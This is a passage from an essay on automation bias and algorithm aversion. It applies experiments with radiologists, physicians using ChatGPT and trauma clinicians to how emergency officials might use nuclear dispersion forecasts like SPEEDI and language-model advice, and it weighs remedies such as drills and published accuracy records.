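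*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need to tailor the decision to an individual. Otherwise they favoured humans by 0.50 standard deviations. This would explain why Japanese officials rejected SPEEDI even if they had no general dislike of computers, because they believed the system could do nothing useful without a source term.

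### Professionals who follow wrong advice

Training and experience reduce automation bias but often don't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

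In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without help from AI. The table shows how often they rated a scan as clear when the AI had marked a bulging artery that was not there.

| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated clear, no AI | Brain scans rated clear, false AI finding |
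|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The most experienced readers of brain scans never accepted the false findings, but each percentage in the brain-scan half of the table is based on only 30 readings. The mammogram figures probably exaggerate what happens in a clinic, because the researchers deliberately built up the readers' trust in a system that then failed often.

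Doctors make similar mistakes with language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the other half (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The result concerns how doctors respond to a model's errors, which a better model would make less often.

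People may recognise that an automated estimate is wrong and follow it anyway. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents received misleading risk estimates for breast images. They still changed the patient's treatment plan to fit the wrong estimate in 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly. An official could likewise doubt a forecast dose but still order the evacuation it implies.

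### What a deadline changes

The evidence is inconsistent on whether time pressure makes people rely more on outside tools. *Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a way of measuring reliance on AI, cites seven studies as robust evidence that it does, but Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, point to earlier research in which people relied on automation less when time was short.

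In one experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. Half the images had a time limit. The AI improved performance overall, but about 7% of the time it led someone to replace a correct estimate with a wrong one. The time limit did not make this more frequent, but it made the final estimates in these cases less accurate, because hurried experts gave the AI's figure more weight.

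In an emergency, advice may also come too late to have much effect. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 trauma clinicians 12 simulated cases of injured children. A voice described each patient for about a minute and a half while a clock counted down, and the clinicians then had another 30 seconds to decide on blood transfusion and brain surgery. In some cases a simulated AI summarised the information, and in others it also recommended a decision, which was wrong a quarter of the time.

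The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with recommendations as with no AI (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.7). The summary alone brought no significant improvement. But the recommendation appeared only after the voice had finished, and in about a third of decisions the clinician had already answered and moved on. These early answers were right 64% of the time, compared with 56% without AI, and their accuracy did not differ significantly between cases where the recommendation was right and cases where it was wrong. The recommendations therefore probably account for only part of the gain.

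Two earlier experiments reviewed by Mastrianni and colleagues help explain the mixed findings, because in both, people with less time tended to keep the first answer they had, whether it was the AI's or their own. In one, participants saw an AI's prediction at the start, and those with less time stayed closer to it even when it was wrong. In the other, participants made their own decision before they saw the AI's recommendation, and those with less time were less likely to change their minds.

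A forecast should probably reach officials in the first briefing, before they have settled on a plan. In March 2011 ministers chose circular zones without seeing a map, and they would have had to reverse that decision to act on a map that arrived an hour later. However, a wrong forecast is also harder to dislodge if it comes first.

In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who deliberated longer rejected more of the AI's wrong advice but also more of its correct advice, so more time does not necessarily improve calibration. Participants facing higher stakes tended to defer more to wrong advice, though the difference was not statistically significant.

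### Confidence, explanations and fluent language

A language model's wording, as well as its accuracy, can affect how much an official trusts it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports that in a study of 301 participants by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Explanations can help if they show where the model's reasoning differs from the user's, because that gives the user something specific to check.

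*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that readers take an unhedged statement as a confident one. Developers often train models on people's ratings of answers, and raters tend to prefer confident-sounding answers whether or not they are correct, so training can reward sounding certain. Hedging may not solve the problem. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites a finding that people trusted a model more when it expressed a medium level of uncertainty, perhaps because a modest answer seems honest.

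These findings make fluency a plausible danger, but the size of its effect is unknown. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that directly tested whether fluent language makes clinicians more prone to automation bias.

Zhong and Xu showed 322 emergency officials in China AI recommendations that differed in how closely the reasoning matched the officials' own and in how much empathy the wording expressed. Matching reasoning had a strong effect on whether officials adopted the advice, and empathy had a weaker one. The researchers think matching reasoning matters because it gives officials a rationale they can defend if they are blamed later. The study did not test whether officials could tell good advice from bad, and a language model can write a defensible rationale for either.

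### How far the experiments apply to officials

Many of these experiments used students or people recruited online, who behave somewhat differently from professionals. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), when the AI gave a wrong verdict with no explanation, online participants were also wrong 75.5% of the time, and professional tutors 66.0%. When the AI gave only written reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly.

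Professionals can also rely too little on advice. Logg and colleagues compared 301 online participants with 70 people who worked in American national security, on tasks that included forecasts of world events. The professionals gave much less weight to advice from any source, and their accuracy suffered. They are the participants who most resemble senior officials in a crisis centre, so the result suggests that such officials may rely too little on a forecast where the public would rely on it too much.

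The figures for inexperienced readers are probably the better guide to how a governor would use a dispersion map, because a governor may have handled many floods without ever using one. Doctors are a better comparison for governors than students are, since they make serious decisions for a living, but a radiologist reads thousands of images and often learns which readings were wrong.

### Why a rare emergency is the hardest case

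Officials need feedback to learn how far to trust an adviser, but severe reactor accidents are so rare that an official will probably face one at most. Even ten correct forecasts in a row couldn't quite rule out, at the usual 5% level, an adviser that fails a quarter of the time, because such an adviser has a 5.6% chance of getting all ten right.

The official also has no time to make up for the missing record, because even a light breeze can carry a plume to a town 10 km away in less than two hours.

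When officials have little else to judge a system by, they give great weight to any fault they can see, as they did in Japan with the assumed release rate. A visible error in the wind forecast could have damaged trust in a similar way. If ministers had followed the forecast on the morning of 12 March and then seen radiation rise inland, they would have had reason to distrust the system, and might have ignored the useful map that arrived on the 15th.

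### Remedies and the evidence for them

Drills with wrong or missing data would show officials how they can still use a forecast when part of it fails. Japan's drills supplied a source term, so participants never practised without one. The mammogram experiment shows the risk of practising only with forecasts that work, since it used ten correct suggestions to create trust. The trial in Pakistan suggests that a course on AI's weaknesses is not enough.

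The evidence for drills that include failures is therefore indirect, and the 2015 forecasting studies suggest that such drills need care, because people who only watch a model err may abandon it. A useful drill would include one run that has no release data but gets the direction right, one whose plume arrives three hours early, and one in still air that is wrong. Afterwards, the officials should compare each forecast with what they would have done without it.

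Published accuracy records could supply some of the experience that officials lack. A forecasting centre can run a unit-release forecast for every plant every day and compare the predicted winds with measured ones. Comparing them in three-hour blocks would give 2,920 comparisons per plant a year, although neighbouring blocks are not independent. The centre should break the record down by weather so that officials can look up the accuracy for still mornings, for example. Wind comparisons cannot test predictions of a reactor's release, and they provide little evidence about the accuracy of rain forecasts.

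*AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026) reports that emergency managers choosing AI products have limited standardised information about how those products perform in real work.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that offers some support for telling users how reliable an automated adviser is. In the trial, 72 AI-trained physicians received six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, with errors planted in the recommendations for three cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a score and a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

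The trial cannot separate the effects of the general record and the traffic light. The traffic light probably had the larger effect, because a single average cannot show which three recommendations are wrong. General warnings also tend to work poorly. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

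Checking a forecast against one measurement is useful only if the measurement could show that the forecast is wrong. Suppose an official thinks a forecast direction has a 50% chance of being right. A monitor in the predicted path would show a rise in radiation 90% of the time if the direction is right and 20% of the time if it is wrong. A rise would then increase the official's confidence to 82%, and no rise would reduce it to 11%. Staff should write down the reading they expect before they look, or they may repeat the false match at Three Mile Island.

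Before a release there is no radiation to measure, but staff can check the forecast against the measured wind. On the morning of 12 March 2011, a wind vane near the ground at Fukushima would have shown that SPEEDI's forecast was wrong, but readings at the height of the plant's stack would have matched the forecast and falsely reassured staff. Staff therefore have to check the wind at the height where material might leak.

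A different kind of check is to make officials record their own decision before they see the forecast. Mastrianni and colleagues note that this can reduce acceptance of AI advice whether or not the advice is right, so it reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance.

A human forecaster beside the decision maker could bring experience that the decision maker lacks. The medical experiments support this, as experienced readers were better at resisting wrong advice. But the forecaster needs experience with the model itself. The national security professionals' results suggest that seniority in emergency work is no substitute.

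The forecaster should also be able to adjust the output, for example by bringing forward a plume's arrival. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it even slightly. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) combined 32 experiments on remedies for algorithm aversion and found a modest overall effect of 0.23. Greater use doesn't guarantee better-calibrated trust, so the centre should compare the accuracy of the adjusted and original forecasts.

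An adviser that flags when not to use it is easiest to build if designers know its weaknesses. A dispersion program could mark any forecast with wind below 2 metres per second, or with rain near the plume. Designers have to set the threshold carefully, because if most forecasts carry a warning, officials will learn to ignore the warning or the system, as Parasuraman and Riley's account of false alarms predicts.

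### Where the comparison with a language model holds and where it breaks

An official cannot fully check either a dispersion model or a language model before the deadline, and both can be reliable on one part of a question and worthless on another. The experiments on algorithm aversion and automation bias used tools ranging from simple statistical models to ChatGPT, so the human weaknesses they found are not limited to one technology.

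Dispersion models and language models differ most in how predictable their errors are. A dispersion model applies known physics to one kind of question. Forecasters can say in advance that it will be less accurate in still air, in rain and over steep terrain, and its record from last winter is a fair guide to how it will perform this winter. A language model can answer questions about the plume, the law and the hospital's bus fleet, but its success with two of these is weak evidence that it will be right about the third. A small change in the question may also change its answer.

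SPEEDI and language models tend to mislead officials in opposite ways. SPEEDI's dose figures were plainly not real, and officials discarded them along with its forecast of the plume's direction, which was sound. A language model's wrong answers usually read as well as its right ones, so officials have no similar reason to doubt them. However, officials can ask a language model what assumptions its advice rests on and what would change that advice, which they could not do with a contour map. This is valuable when the reply gives staff something they can check, but a reply that is merely persuasive is dangerous.

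The traffic light in the 2026 trial relied on three other language models, which could detect enough of the planted errors to help physicians. But models trained on similar text may share a mistake and approve it. A wind vane avoids this problem because its reading does not depend on the forecast it is used to check.

Track records also go out of date sooner. The 2025 Pakistani trial used GPT-4o and the 2026 trial used ChatGPT-5.1, so a hospital that had spent a year learning how the first model behaved would have had to start again with the second. An emergency centre should therefore keep a fixed set of past cases, including some with missing data, and rerun them whenever the supplier changes the model. Officials should treat the new version as having no track record until it has been tested on these cases.
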